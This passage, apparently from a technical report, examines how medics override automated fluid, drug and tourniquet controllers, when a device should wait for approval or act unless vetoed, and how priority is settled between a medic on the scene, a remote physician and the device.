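Changing a target counts as an override only once the controller is working towards that target. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten systems and found none that set its own target. The first target is therefore an instruction, and a later change overrides what the pump is doing in response. The change can be small. When Snider and colleagues lowered the target for some of their pigs, they did so 2 mmHg at a time, and the controller continued to choose the flow.

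"Pause" can mean stopping the pump, or stopping the algorithm and leaving the pump running at its last rate. With norepinephrine, stopping the pump could make blood pressure collapse, while leaving it running repeats what happened to the pig in the ambulance, when the algorithm froze and the drug kept flowing. The button's label should therefore make clear which one it does. The standby mode in the surgical study was unambiguous because the system kept monitoring but gave no fluid.

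If a manual flow setting has no time limit, a medic who is called away may leave a pump running at 100 mL per minute for an hour. If the setting expires automatically, the controller may resume treatment the medic deliberately stopped. A reminder before the time runs out reduces both risks but takes some of the medic's attention.

Lifting a safety limit is also different from routine approval. The controller that Rinehart and colleagues tested could give at most 500 mL before the anaesthetist had to authorise more. Giving that authorisation was part of normal operation, so it was not an override. Letting the pump exceed a safety limit would be an override, for example because a casualty is bleeding faster than the designers expected.

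### Hybrid controllers

Some controllers have only an on-off switch. Once started, they calculate and deliver every dose until someone stops them, so a medic who disagrees with one dose has to end the whole treatment. Snider and colleagues call a controller "hybrid" if it mostly runs by itself but lets the user set an output by hand or change the target without stopping and resetting the controller.

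Stopping and resetting can discard what the controller has learned about the casualty. In the surgical study, the heart's response to a dose, scaled to a standard volume, was an average increase of about 10% for the first three doses and 18% from the eighth onwards. This is weak evidence of learning because individual responses varied widely, but an adaptive controller does depend on its record of earlier responses.

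A hybrid controller keeps that record, but the record now includes a period when the medic was controlling the pump, and the controller may misinterpret the data from that period.

### Handing control back

Suppose the proportional-integral pump from the earlier example has a target mean pressure of 65 mmHg. Kp is still 4 mL per minute for each mmHg, but Ki is reduced to 0.2 mL per minute for each mmHg-minute. The accumulated error is contributing a steady 10 mL per minute when the chest casualty's pressure falls to 50 mmHg. The error is now 15 mmHg, so the pump calculates a flow of 4 × 15 + 10 = 70 mL per minute.

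The medic suspects trapped air and doesn't want to waste blood, so they fix the flow at 10 mL per minute and work on the chest. The pressure stays at 50 mmHg, 15 below the target, for ten minutes. If the controller keeps calculating in the background, the accumulated error grows by 15 × 10 = 150 mmHg-minutes, which adds 0.2 × 150 = 30 mL per minute to the integral term. The medic then releases the air with a needle, the pressure returns to 65, and they switch back to automatic control. The error is now zero, but the pump starts at 40 mL per minute instead of 10.

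Engineers call this integral windup. The accumulated error shrinks only while pressure is above the target. At 5 mmHg above, the extra 150 mmHg-minutes would take 30 minutes to clear, although the proportional term would meanwhile reduce the flow by 20 mL per minute. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) warns that windup can also occur when a pump reaches its maximum rate or the signal drops out, and lists measures against it among the core safety mechanisms.

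The simplest remedy is to stop adding to the accumulated error while a person controls the pump. In the example, this removes the whole 30 mL per minute. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reports similar guidance for heating and ventilation, where the preferred solution is to disable the controller whenever the equipment is off.

Other anti-windup methods would help less here, because they address different situations:

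- The anaesthesia controller in *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* caps the integral term. With a cap of 20 mL per minute, the casualty's pump would restart at 20 instead of 40.
- Some designs stop accumulating error when the pump reaches its maximum rate. The calculated flow in the example never exceeds 100 mL per minute, so a pump with a higher maximum would get no protection.
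- Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, tested a norepinephrine controller on a bench rig. It reduces the accumulated error only when pressure is within 5 mmHg of the target. With an error of 15, that rule would do nothing during the medic's ten minutes and would start to work only after the needle had restored the pressure.

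A specification that lists "anti-windup" therefore does not establish that a medic can safely hold the pump by hand and then let go.

Stopping the accumulation also leaves a second problem. Suppose the medic switches back while the pressure is still 50. The flow jumps at once from 10 to 70 mL per minute, because the controller takes no account of the rate the medic had chosen. Bumpless transfer is the name for methods that avoid this jump. One of them, back-calculation, also prevents windup by continually correcting the integral term:

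rate of change of integral term = Ki × error + (actual flow − calculated flow) / Tt

Tt is a time constant that sets how quickly the correction acts. The HVAC review gives this formula for equipment that has reached its limits, but it also works if "actual flow" is the flow set by hand. With Tt at one minute, a manual flow of 10 mL per minute and an error of 15, the calculated flow settles at 13 mL per minute, so the flow changes by only 3 mL per minute when the controller takes over.

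*Adaptive Control* (2024) describes another method, in which the controller repeatedly replaces its target with the current reading while a person is in control and stores the manual setting as if it were its own. If the reading has been steady, the first automatic output equals the last manual one. An incremental controller calculates only changes to the present output, so it starts from the person's last setting. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) demonstrated smooth switching from manual to automatic control with this approach, in an engineering experiment with no patient.

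However, a smooth restart is sometimes wrong. Suppose the medic stopped the pump only to change an empty blood bag, and the pressure is 50. If the controller adjusts its integral term to make the transfer smooth, it restarts at zero and, while the error stays at 15, adds 3 mL per minute each minute. After five minutes the casualty is getting 15 mL per minute, instead of the 70 the controller would have given without the interruption. A flow the medic chose for clinical reasons is a good starting point for the controller, but a zero flow during a bag change is not. The controller can distinguish them only if the medic has separate controls for fixing the flow and for pausing.

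### Telling the device what the medic gave

Even after a smooth restart, the controller has no record of treatment that bypassed the pump. The Army's adaptive controller estimates how much fluid it takes to raise a casualty's blood pressure by 1 mmHg. Suppose the pump gives 50 mL while the medic gives another 100 mL through a second line, and pressure rises by 15 mmHg. The true figure is 10 mL per mmHg, but the controller counts only the pump's 50 mL and calculates 3.3. To raise pressure by 6 mmHg per minute, it would then set a flow of 20 mL per minute when the casualty needs 60.

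Safety limits fail in a similar way. A pump allowed to give 500 mL without further approval will give all 500 even if the medic has just given a unit by hand. FDA's nonbinding guidance therefore recommends that a device prompt the user for information about manual treatment before it resumes automatic control. It also suggests that limits on the total dose account for treatment the body has not yet responded to. Answering the prompt takes time, and a medic with four casualties may not remember the amount. An "amount unknown" option that restarts the pump under tighter limits would be safer than forcing the medic to guess.

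### Acts that are hard to classify

Moving a sensor is an override if the purpose is to change what the device does. A medic who moves a finger clip from a cold hand to a warm one is correcting a measurement, so this is not an override. But a medic who lowers an arterial pressure gauge to reduce the dose is overriding the pump by falsifying its reading. A gauge that sits 10 cm too low reads about 7 mmHg too high, which would make the example pump deliver almost 30 mL per minute less. This kind of override is particularly bad because it has no bounds or time limit, the log records it as a change in the casualty, and any alarm that uses the same reading becomes unreliable.

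Setting an extreme target to force a large dose is clearly an override, but it is the wrong way to give the dose. Suppose the casualty's mean pressure is 55 and the medic wants to give 100 mL quickly. Raising the target from 65 to 90 increases the proportional part of the flow from 40 to 140 mL per minute, but the pump does not stop at 100 mL. If the medic is distracted, it keeps going until the pressure approaches 90, which could reopen the wound. The accumulated error also grows faster and remains after the medic restores the old target. A button that gives a fixed dose avoids these problems. The surgical system had one, which may partly explain why clinicians never used its extreme targets, although the study didn't test this.

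A device can reverse a medic's manual override. In *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems*, Snider, Vega and colleagues (2022) connected an automatic tourniquet and an infusion controller to a silicone arm with water flowing through it. When someone loosened the tourniquet by hand, the software detected renewed bleeding within 30 seconds and began to tighten it again. The researchers intended this, because the loosening represented a tourniquet slipping during transport. But a medic who wants to replace a tourniquet with a dressing also has to loosen it, and the software could not distinguish this from slipping. The medic's action meets the definition of an override, but it would last less than a minute unless the device had a control for suspending automatic tightening.

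Omissions are the hardest case. Suppose there are four casualties in the vehicle but the tablet ranks only three, because the fourth man's sensor never connected. The medic has no recommendation about him to reject. Adding him to the list is an override because it changes the ranking. But if the medic trusts the list and misses the omission, the log will show no overrides, just as it would for a perfect list.

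Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes the same problem in military targeting, where software may remove options before a commander sees them. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people see the alternatives but give too much weight to the machine's choice. He would require systems to show competing options and uncertainty. For triage, that would mean listing every casualty the system has detected, including those it cannot classify. The list would still omit anyone the system never detected. In a training exercise that Talbert recounts, software missed a man leaving a hotel, and an analyst found him only by reviewing the original video. A medic could do the equivalent by counting the casualties in person and comparing the number with the list.

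The same applies to treatments. If a casualty needs a chest needle and the tablet can recommend blood but not the needle, the medic has no advice about the needle to reject. The medic can refuse the blood, but has to think of the needle without the tablet's help.

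## Waiting for approval or acting unless stopped

The pump treating the chest casualty could calculate a dose of blood, show it on a screen and wait for the medic to press a button, or it could start the dose at once and let the medic stop it. The two versions would use the same sensor, algorithm and pump. They differ only in what happens when the medic does nothing, and a medic with four casualties will often do nothing because they are treating someone else.

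Under recommend-and-wait, which aviation researchers call "management by consent", the system does not act until a person approves. Under act-unless-vetoed, which they call "management by exception", the system acts and a person may stop it.

### Ten levels of automation

The usual scale for this choice comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles in 1978. Later researchers usually cite it in roughly this form, shown here with examples from the vehicle:

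| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The medic reads the pressure and sets the flow |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | The tablet suggests a transfusion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The pump waits for a button press |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The pump counts down for 30 seconds |
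| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The pump starts a dose and displays it |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request or when its own rules call for it | The pump treats without a message |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The pump has no stop control |

A system that recommends an action and waits for approval is at level 5, or level 4 if the medic has to carry out the advice by hand. Systems that act unless vetoed are at levels 6 to 9, provided that a stop control works. A veto can prevent a dose at level 6 but can only cut it short at level 7. Most fluid and oxygen controllers work at level 7 or above.

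A single automation level poorly describes a device that automates some tasks more than others. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under this scheme, a pump could be rated fully automatic in measuring pressure and calculating a dose, even if it waits for approval before giving the dose.

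### PACC-MAN's change of default

PACC-MAN, the fluid and drug system with the one-tap override, has used both defaults. According to Johnson, from 2015 to 2018 its algorithm detected a need and displayed a message such as "bolus required" (a bolus is a dose given quickly), and somebody pressed a button to deliver it. Since 2018 the system has adjusted treatment itself within set limits, and the provider steps in only when the algorithm's choices contradict their clinical judgement. Johnson calls the two stages "wait for consent" and "manage by exception". He says human reaction time was the bottleneck on every cycle of the first stage, but that this stage also minimised bias in the studies, presumably because the algorithm chose the treatment and the researcher only delivered it.

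*Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation* (Patel, Goenaga-Diaz and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of an automatic version in pigs. The researchers removed 30% of each pig's blood, blocked the aorta with a balloon for 30 minutes and then returned the blood. This injury leaves the blood vessels slack and the blood pressure unstable. PACC-MAN ran the treatment for the next 255 minutes. In the five pigs analysed, mean blood pressure was in the target range of 60 to 70 mmHg for 77% of the time. It was too low for 46% of the first hour, but for only about 1% of the time after that. The study had no comparison group.

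In a second experiment, described in *Precision Automated Critical Care Management*, Ganapathy, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of the algorithm in 12 pigs with the same injury. The newer version used two more measurements, lactate and urine output, added a second drug to tighten the blood vessels, and gave fluid in smaller doses. It gave a median of 37.5 mL of clear fluid per kilogram, compared with 67.5 mL for the older one, and both kept pressure in range for about 80% of the time. In a 2026 summary, Johnson counts more than 200 large-animal studies and reports that fully automatic treatment matched the results of surgeons at the bedside, and that pressure strayed from the target a seventh as much during 24 hours of care for pigs with bleeding in the brain.

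These results come from people with a financial interest in the technology. Johnson and three of his co-authors on the 12-pig study co-founded Certus Critical Care, a company that contributes to the project, and Patel is its paid consultant. The experiments also don't settle which default is better. Both groups of pigs in Ganapathy's study were treated automatically, and the comparison with surgeons was between automatic and manual care, so neither shows how much would change if a person had to approve each dose. Development at Pittsburgh, by contrast, has moved toward less automation, from the automatic ReFit to the semi-closed CRUISE.

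### Approval and automation in seven volunteers

One small experiment in people included both defaults. In *Closed-loop- and decision-assist-guided fluid therapy of human hemorrhage* (2017), researchers bled seven healthy volunteers on three separate visits and replaced the lost volume differently each time. One method was a fixed formula that gave large boluses based on body weight. In another, called decision assist, an algorithm recommended the fluid and a person acted on the recommendation. In the third, the algorithm controlled the fluid by itself.

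| | Formula boluses | Approved recommendations | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid given, mL per kg | 30 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Equivalent for a 70 kg adult | 2,100 mL | about 390 mL | about 290 mL |
| Change in fluid outside the blood vessels, mL per kg | +17 | +3 | −0.3 |

All three methods reached the target blood pressure within 60 minutes. The formula was the slowest to help. Pressure fell by a further 10 mmHg at first, and the mean after 20 minutes was 57 mmHg, compared with 69 mmHg under full automation.

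The main difference in fluid use was between the formula and the algorithm. Requiring a person to approve the algorithm's recommendations added about 100 mL of fluid per adult, which is less than the variation between volunteers. Seven people are too few to rule out a real difference, but nearly all the fluid saving remained with the approval step. However, the conditions favoured approval because the laboratory staff had only one healthy subject to treat and knew when the bleeding would start.

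### Defibrillators and cockpits

Some defibrillators, which shock a heart out of a fatal rhythm, wait for approval, while others act unless stopped. A semi-automatic model analyses the rhythm and prompts the user to press a button. A fully automatic model gives a warning and delivers the shock itself. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* compared the two types among lay people in simulated emergencies. Without any instruction, 226 of 236 participants (96%) delivered a shock, and 15 minutes of theory made them faster with both types.

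Recommend-and-wait can therefore work even for untrained people, at least when they have one patient and one button. But approval checks only part of the decision. A bystander cannot tell whether the device has read the heart rhythm correctly, though they can see whether someone is touching the patient and might also be shocked. Similarly, approval from the medic with the pump is most useful when the medic has information the device lacks, such as a wet sleeve where the line has come loose, and least useful when the medic could only repeat the device's calculation.

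In an experiment published in 2001, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked airline pilots to approve or refuse proposed changes to a flight plan, and the pilots accepted some changes without noticing the conflicts in them. A medic may be in a worse position, because a pilot's main job is to manage the aircraft, while the pump is one of many things a medic has to attend to.

### The case for acting first

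The argument for act-unless-vetoed depends on four premises:

- Delay harms the casualty.
- Medics are too busy to approve each action promptly.
- The system is rarely wrong.
- When it is wrong, the medic will stop it in time.

Delay harms people who are bleeding. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports DARPA's $73 Million Push for Shelf-Stable Synthetic Blood* (2026) cites a study of combat injuries in Afghanistan which suggested that a patient who needs a transfusion has 36 minutes to receive it before the odds of survival drop sharply. A medic who takes 20 seconds to approve a request uses less than 1% of that time. Approval becomes dangerous when a request goes unanswered for minutes, or when there are many requests. The pigs in Patel's study needed a median of 8.5 interventions an hour. If each intervention had waited two minutes for approval, the delays would have added up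 to 17 minutes an hour.

The workload premise is plausible for the same reason. If all four casualties in the vehicle needed treatment at the pigs' rate, the medic would face 34 requests an hour, or one every 106 seconds. *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers* makes a similar case for drugs that tighten blood vessels. Skilled staff must watch these drugs closely, and in a mass-casualty event nobody may be free to do so. But the experiments have not shown that automation reduces a medic's workload. Johnson lists the equivalence with bedside surgeons under "cognitive load", but similar results in the pigs do not measure how hard anyone was working. Supervision also takes effort, since a medic must check what the pump is doing before vetoing a dose.

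The premise that errors are rare has less support. Patel and colleagues excluded one of their eight pigs because of an error with pump rates and another because of mistakes in producing the injury. Those exclusions are reasonable in a study of physiology, but they leave the published results without an error rate for the whole system. Patel and colleagues also did not test how the algorithm would handle unreliable pressure readings outside the laboratory.

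Some errors leave the controlled variable on target. In Ganapathy's experiment, the older algorithm gave almost twice as much fluid as the newer one for the same time in the target range. Much of that fluid was probably unnecessary, but a medic watching the pressure would not have known. One pig treated by the newer algorithm kept needing fluid and high drug doses. After it died, the researchers found that its bowel had twisted and lost its blood supply.

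A low error rate per action can also mean a high chance of error per casualty. At 8.5 interventions an hour, a pig would have had 36 over the whole 255 minutes. If 5% of them were wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 84%.

A medic who is too busy to approve a dose is usually also too busy to veto a bad one in time, which requires noticing it, working out what is wrong and reaching the pump. Patel's algorithm gave 5 mL per kilogram over two minutes, or 350 mL at a body weight of 70 kg. A medic squeezing a breathing bag for the man with the head injury could fail to notice the dose until all of it had been given. Someone who is free to watch can veto a dose in time, as anaesthesia teams did in Rinehart's surgical study, but each of those teams had only one patient.

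### Working the comparison

A short calculation shows how the premises combine. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, H the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, and D the harm of delaying a right one. Let c be the chance that a medic catches an error when asked for approval, and v the chance that a medic vetoes a wrong action in time. Assume for now that medics never block right actions. Then:

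expected harm of waiting = (1 − p)D + p(1 − c)H

expected harm of acting first = p(1 − v)H

Acting first is better when its expected harm is smaller, which simplifies to:

p(c − v)H < (1 − p)D

The left side is the harm from errors that an approval step would catch and a veto would miss, and the right side is the harm from delaying correct actions.

Suppose that p = 0.05, c = 0.6 and v = 0.3. The left side is 0.05 × 0.3 × H = 0.015H, and the right side is 0.95D. If a wrong action does 20 times as much harm as a delay (H = 20D), the left side is 0.3D, so acting first is better. If it does 100 times as much (H = 100D), the left side is 1.5D, so waiting for approval is better. The two options break even at about H = 63D.

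These inputs are invented. None of the animal or volunteer experiments measured c or v, and the result is sensitive to both. If the medic is so busy that v drops to 0.05 while c stays at 0.6, the break-even point falls to about 35D, which favours waiting. But a rushed medic may also approve requests without reading them, a form of automation bias. If that reduces c to 0.3, the break-even point rises to 76D. When c and v are equal, requiring approval catches nothing extra and only adds delay, so acting first is better however large H is.

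This makes overload a weaker argument for automation than it first appears. Overload raises D because requests wait longer, but it could raise or lower c − v, depending on whether it harms approvals or vetoes more.

Medics also block right actions. Suppose that blocking a right action does 10D of harm, and that medics refuse 5% of right actions when asked for approval and stop 1% when they hold a veto. The right-hand side of the comparison then rises from 0.95D to about 1.28D. The break-even value of H rises from 63D to about 86D, so acting first is still worse than waiting for approval at H = 100D.

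The formula only compares the two defaults with each other. If p is high enough, both do more harm than a medic working without the machine, and the right choice is to switch it off.

### Defaults that vary by treatment

Since H and D differ between treatments, the same device can use both defaults. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, a review, describes a civilian trial that did this with 38 patients having abdominal or orthopaedic surgery. A controller adjusted norepinephrine by itself, while separate software only advised on small doses of fluid. Patients treated this way spent less time with blood pressure more than 10% below their usual level than those treated manually under the same plan. The trial tested only the combination, so it does not show whether advice was the better default for fluid.

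The review also covers a trial of fully automatic norepinephrine dosing in 40 intensive care patients after heart surgery. Over two hours, patients under automatic control had low blood pressure for 1.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% under standard care. Norepinephrine is a good candidate for automatic adjustment because it needs frequent small changes and an excess wears off within minutes. But these patients had staff close by, and automatic control within a range leaves open who should start the drug.

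For the vehicle, the comparison might lead to defaults like these, which nobody has tested as a set:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Harm of waiting | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing oxygen flow within a range | Small and quickly reversible | Can grow within minutes | Act |
| Giving 100 mL of clear fluid | Usually small, but hard to remove | Moderate | Act, up to a total that the medic has approved |
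| Adjusting norepinephrine within a range | Moderate; wears off in minutes | High | Act within the range and ask outside it |
| Starting one of the last two units of blood | Another casualty may go without | High | Wait |
| Putting a needle through the chest wall | Possible permanent injury | Very high with trapped air | Wait if a trained person is present |

The limits on a device matter as much as the type of treatment it gives. If the SAVE-O2 AI device had needed approval to exceed 10 litres per minute, it could still have made ordinary adjustments on its own, but a poor signal could not have caused it to increase to full flow without anyone noticing.

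Smaller doses reduce H directly. The newer PACC-MAN algorithm usually gave 1.5 mL per kilogram at a time, about 105 mL for a 70 kg person, while the older one gave 350 mL. If a medic notices a mistake only after a dose has finished, less than a third as much fluid has been wasted. The newer algorithm did not give many more doses, with 47 in one group of pigs and 43 in the other. Pressure also overshot less, peaking at a median of 72 mmHg instead of 76.

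A medic can also approve a quantity in advance. With Rinehart's surgical controller, one authorisation covered five doses. Such a system waits for approval of the total, then gives each dose unless the medic stops it. The medic makes a decision they can make well, such as how much of the remaining fluid this casualty may have, and the pump controls the timing.

### What silence should mean

If nobody responds to a request, a recommend-and-wait system takes no action, while an act-unless-vetoed system proceeds. With a timeout, the system waits for a set period before proceeding. For example, a pump might show a dose, count down for 30 seconds and begin if nobody objects, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

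A countdown can be better than either simple default. Keep the values from the example above, and suppose that 30 seconds' warning raises v from 0.3 to 0.45 and costs a tenth of the full delay, 0.1D. The expected harm per action is then:

| Default | H = 20D | H = 100D |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 1.35D | 2.95D |
| Act at once | 0.70D | 3.50D |
| Act after 30 seconds | 0.65D | 2.85D |

The countdown is the best choice in both columns, but only if the medic uses the warning. If v stays at 0.3 because the medic is looking elsewhere, the countdown's figures become 0.80D and 3.60D, slightly worse than acting at once. A designer who adds a countdown therefore needs evidence that medics notice it. A fixed countdown also suits some actions poorly, because thirty seconds is a long delay when a casualty's blood pressure is collapsing and gives a medic little time to decide whether to use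 the last unit of blood.

A medic's silence may mean that they are content with a dose, haven't seen the message, or can't respond. A device can separate some of these cases by asking for acknowledgement, which could be one tap to mean "seen, carry on". Without a tap, the pump would operate as unsupervised. It might then continue small adjustments within the approved range, withhold scarce blood and sound a louder alarm. The device should also not count silence as consent when its screen or speaker has failed.

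A recommended dose may be wrong if the medic approves it ten minutes after the pressure reading it was based on. The approval request should expire once the readings have changed enough to alter the advice, and the pump should then calculate a new dose instead of giving the old one.

### Treatment without a medic's decision

Some military projects would remove the approval step. Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage, or MASH, is a three-year DARPA programme to develop robots that find and stop bleeding inside the abdomen and pelvis. The robots are meant to control the bleeding for at least 48 hours, until the casualty reaches a surgeon. DARPA asked for proposals in September 2025, with a budget of $32.4 million, and NextGen Defense reported that the first phase would start in summer 2026.

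A medic would be present but have little authority over the operation. In DARPA's solicitation, *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (2025), the medic gives "limited oversight and support", while the autonomous system must manage the choice of treatment and even "whether to treat". In the programme's questions and answers, DARPA's *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage* (2025), the medic may position the robot, change its tools and make scans by hand, but cannot be relied on to make surgical decisions.

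In effect, DARPA assumes that c is close to zero. If a medic cannot judge whether the robot has found the right vessel, asking for approval adds delay and catches few errors. But the same lack of surgical knowledge makes v low, so safety depends on keeping p and H small. DARPA's detection target is a positive predictive value of 95%, so a robot that met the target and operated on every reported bleed would operate on a nonexistent bleed one time in 20. The risk is realistic, because in the post-2001 wars more than 10% of evacuations for suspected internal torso bleeding turned out not to involve any.

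The medic may still have information that the robot lacks, for example that the casualty is expectant or that someone else needs the robot more. A medic can make those judgements without surgical training, so a design could let only the medic decide whether to begin and leave the surgical steps to the robot. Under DARPA's wording, the system makes that decision. A veto during the operation is harder to design, because stopping a robot halfway through closing a vessel could cause more bleeding than letting it finish. To stop safely, the robot would have to complete or reverse the current step before withdrawing.

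None of these systems is close to being used on casualties. MASH teams will test their systems in large animals, and the machines need to work only in a laboratory. Field medics are scheduled to try a demonstrator or mock-up around month 30, and each team must describe how the medic and the system will interact.

In a separate project, *Medical Swarm Robotics for Extraction and Life-Saving Interventions*, DARPA asked for small robots that could reach casualties who have no medic, cannot treat themselves and have no comrade nearby. The robots might link together to drag a casualty 10 metres, clamp around a limb as a tourniquet, or inject a drug. Applications closed in June 2026, and teams may demonstrate their robots on training phantoms, animals or cadavers.

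Under recommend-and-wait, a casualty whom nobody can reach would get no treatment unless someone could approve it over a radio link. That makes the case for acting first much stronger than it is in the vehicle. The case is still stronger for a tourniquet than for an injection, because a person who arrives within about two hours can usually remove an unnecessary tourniquet before the casualty loses the limb, but nobody can undo an injection.

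## Who decides: the medic on the scene, the remote physician or the device

If the pump in the vehicle accepts remote commands, a doctor hundreds of kilometres away can change the chest casualty's blood flow without the medic touching anything. The medic can change it too, and the controller recalculates it every minute. The pump can run at only one speed at a time, so its designers have to decide in advance which setting takes priority when the three settings conflict.

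### How doctors direct medics

Under medical direction, a doctor takes responsibility for treatment that other people give. Much of this direction happens before anyone is wounded, for example through standing protocols, which are written orders for foreseeable decisions such as when to start a transfusion. A medic's scope of practice is the range of treatments they may give at their level of training, and it can exclude treatments they know how to perform.

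In a live consultation, a remote physician advises or directs the medic over the link. Pamplin (2017), in *Telemedicine to Reduce Medical Risk in Austere Environments*, estimated that 70% of the demand for military telemedicine would be for email, texts and images with no live conversation, 25% for telephone or video consultations, and only about 5% for live vital signs or video guidance through a procedure. In one prolonged care exercise, a special operations medic followed a call guide that began with sending pictures of the casualty and the treatment charts. A physician consulted this way relies mostly on what the medic has chosen to send.

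Remote control goes further, because the physician changes the device's settings directly. Goldman (2023), in *Remote Control of Medical Devices*, notes that once a device accepts outside commands, either a person or an algorithm can send them, from the same room or from far away. *Telemedicine and anaesthesia* describes a pilot study in which a computer in Erlangen analysed the brain signals of 11 surgical patients in Munich, about 200 km away, and set their sedative dose. A pump therefore needs to distinguish a physician's remote commands from those sent by software, since the two may not deserve the same authority.

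The US Army awarded $853,668 to develop remote control of two devices in the vehicle, a portable ventilator and a two-channel infusion pump, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff.

### The case for the medic

The medic can examine the casualty and notice problems that the physician's screen does not show, such as trapped air or a loose line. Emory Fry, whose company shared the Army award, told 24x7 that remote operators may lack the local team's understanding of the situation. The medic also knows things that no medical sensor measures, such as whether the vehicle is about to stop for another casualty.

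The medic on the scene doesn't need a communications link to make decisions. *How US Army combat medics are preparing for an Indo-Pacific fight* (Stassis, 2026) lists communication disruptions among the conditions that could delay care in the region. Transmitting can also reveal the sender's position to an enemy. *TATRC Holds Telesurgical Consultation Test during MISL Evaluation Event* describes an Army evaluation that tried short-range sensor links with low electronic signatures.

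Remote control needs a much better network link than a phone call does. In a laboratory test reported in *Reliability and Safety Testing of a Ventilator Remote Control System* (2024), Zhang, Aroulmozhi and colleagues degraded the network between a ventilator and its remote operator. The system became unsafe when bandwidth fell below 12 megabits per second, delay exceeded half a second or more than 1% of data was lost. The breathing curves on the remote screen froze, went out of sync with the ventilator or ran backwards.

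The same system was easy to use when the connection worked. In *Systematic Testing of a Ventilator Remote Control System* (Zhang, Forti and colleagues, 2023), 15 respiratory therapists in Boston or Irvine, California, operated a ventilator in the other city after watching a three-minute training video. They completed all 285 tasks without making an error that could have created a hazard. This simulation shows that trained people can operate a ventilator from across a continent, but not that their settings should take priority over those of someone beside the patient.

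### The case for the remote physician

A remote physician has years more training than a medic and isn't ventilating the casualty by hand in a moving vehicle. Randomised trials suggest that this expertise can help caregivers from a distance. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Telementoring during Resource-Limited Patient Care Simulation*, Pamplin, Veazey and colleagues found that remote mentoring improved caregivers' performance and the survival of a simulated critically ill patient. *Telemedicine Improves Performance of a Two-Incision Lower Leg Fasciotomy by Combat Medics* reports a similar benefit for special operations medics learning to cut open a leg to relieve dangerous pressure, with an expert guiding them through a head-mounted display. In both trials, the people at the scene still provided the hands-on care.

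The largest comparison, *Telemedicine in Disaster Medicine* (Walter, Weber and colleagues, 2026), used a disaster exercise in Hamburg with 151 simulated patients. One treatment tent had a doctor on site, and two had only ambulance workers with basic training. In four more tents, one such worker wore a headset and a body camera and consulted either a remote doctor or a remote paramedic.

| Most qualified adviser | Indicated treatments ordered or given | Median minutes to first order, excluding link failures | Including link failures |
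|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor on site | 56% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Remote doctor | 57% | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| Remote paramedic | 51% | 8.6 | 19.3 |
| None; basic workers only | 8% | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Remote advice appears to have made a large difference, but much of that difference came from permission to treat. About three-quarters of the indicated treatments were pain relief, which the basic workers could not legally give on their own authority. A standing protocol could give them that permission without a communications link. The remote teams could also call on a mobile doctor, who ordered 3 of the 22 pain treatments in the remote-doctor tents and 7 of the 21 in the remote-paramedic tents. There were only seven tents, so the results may partly reflect differences between the teams.

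Being away from the stress of the scene is plausibly an advantage for the remote physician, though none of these trials isolated its effect. The advantage would shrink if one physician had to supervise many casualties. A conference session at AMSUS, the association of US federal health professionals, promoted having a single provider monitor several casualties during evacuation in large-scale combat.

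A medic may also fail to call. *Feasibility and acceptability of pediatric expert teleconsultation during critical ambulance transports* reports a civilian simulation in which paramedics using their normal system tried to reach a physician in only 17 of 36 transports, although the protocol required it. Ten of the 19 transports without an attempt involved a cardiac arrest. Paramedics who had a dedicated video system tried in 34 of 36. A rule that makes treatment depend on a call is therefore least reliable for the sickest casualties, unless calling takes almost no effort.

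### Four rules for a three-way disagreement

AAMI, a US medical technology association, wrote its voluntary *Emergency use guidance for remote control of medical devices* (2020) for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, when staff wanted to adjust ventilators from outside isolation rooms. The guidance calls for a way to resolve conflicting commands and recommends that both the bedside and remote screens show who has control. But it leaves open whether the bedside or the remote operator should have priority, and when either should be locked out.

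At the earlier moment when the chest casualty's mean pressure has dropped to 50 mmHg, the controller calculates a flow of 70 mL per minute. The remote physician sees the low pressure, suspects bleeding and orders 100. The medic hears no breath sounds on the right, suspects trapped air and wants 10 while preparing a needle.

If the highest rank prevails, the pump runs at 100 mL per minute until the medic persuades the physician. A two-minute discussion uses 200 mL of blood instead of 20, and the medic spends those minutes talking instead of treating the chest. Rank would have to mean clinical qualification; otherwise, a vehicle commander with no medical training could set the flow. This rule does let a physician correct a medic's mistake directly, for example by slowing a transfusion that is raising blood pressure enough to reopen a wound.

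A "latest command prevails" rule favours whoever sends commands most often. The controller calculates a new flow every minute, so if its calculations counted as commands, it would cancel the medic's setting within a minute. The rule therefore has to exclude the controller. Delay can also let an older order override a newer one. If the link held the physician's order for 100 mL per minute for 40 seconds and the medic set 10 in the meantime, the physician's order would arrive last and prevail. The pump can prevent this by comparing the times at which people issued their commands, provided that everyone's clocks agree. AAMI asks for a common clock on all the screens, though mainly so that operators can tell whether their data are current.

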